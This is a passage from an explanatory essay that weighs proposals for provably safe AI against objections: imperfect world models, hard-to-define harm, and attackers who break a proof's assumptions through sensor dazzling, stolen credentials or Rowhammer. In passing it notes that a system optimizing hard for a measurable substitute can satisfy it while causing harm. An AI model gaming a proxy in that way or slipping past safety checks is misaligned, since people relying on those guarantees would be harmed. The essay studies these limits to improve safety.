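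*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the domains that matter for today's AI systems, and that a specification can forbid a system from leaving those domains. This addresses revisions to fundamental physics, which are unlikely to affect a model of a car, but it does not provide a usable model of a cell or a crowd.

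Their more general reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. But allowing for more possibilities makes the theorem harder to prove. Suppose the car's designers replaced the network with the exact rule c(x, y) = y − 2x. Sensor errors could still move the car by 0.75, so the same calculation would allow for wind shifts of at most 2.25. To allow for stronger gusts, the designers would need a better sensor, a wider road or a different way of controlling the car.

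Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit, which helps an auditor. However, a car's designer still needs road tests, because they expose the car to effects that nobody thought to put in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible, but they overlook that an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan that works, while a proof of safety needs a model that covers every plan.

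### Harm without a definition

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the second objection themselves. A specification might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can substitute something measurable, but a system that optimizes hard for the substitute may satisfy it while causing harm. Learning the specification from human choices does not remove the problem, because different sets of preferences can explain the same choices.

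One reply is to specify the whole system instead of its parts, because a designer can formally define a collision but not what it means to recognize every pedestrian correctly. Another is to choose a rule stricter than necessary, even though this forbids some harmless actions.

The most convincing reply is to make narrower claims. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to state formally. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. A synthesizer could also reject any sequence that a safety committee has not digitally signed, since Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts can check signatures. The proof would then cover the signature check, while the committee would decide which sequences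 are harmful and could still approve a dangerous one by mistake.

### Adversaries outside the model

An attacker can get around a theorem by violating one of its assumptions. Someone could dazzle the car's sensor until its error exceeds 0.25, or steal valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, which cannot happen in a model where memory changes only when a program writes to it.

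Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how larger components could be built from simple verified ones, such as sensors and memory, and how devices could erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. Each of these proofs needs its own physical model, so an attack the model omits remains possible. The approach is still useful because a small device with few inputs gives an attacker fewer options than a car on a public road.

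There is good evidence that narrow guarantees can withstand attack. Ammann cites a programme run by the US defence agency DARPA in which verified components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, survived sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Those proofs concerned software, so they do not show that the helicopter could not crash. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but does not accept this as a substitute for work on AI safety and thinks that giving up generally capable AI for it would be uncompetitive.

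Even a narrow proof has to describe the machine the customer receives. Ammann lists this as an open problem for the programme, because people who did not carry out the verification need a reason to believe that the proof applies to their system. She points to work on supply-chain security and confidential computing that still needs adapting. Until it is adapted, the buyer of a verified DNA machine has to inspect it, or trust someone who has, to know that its circuits match the design in the proof.
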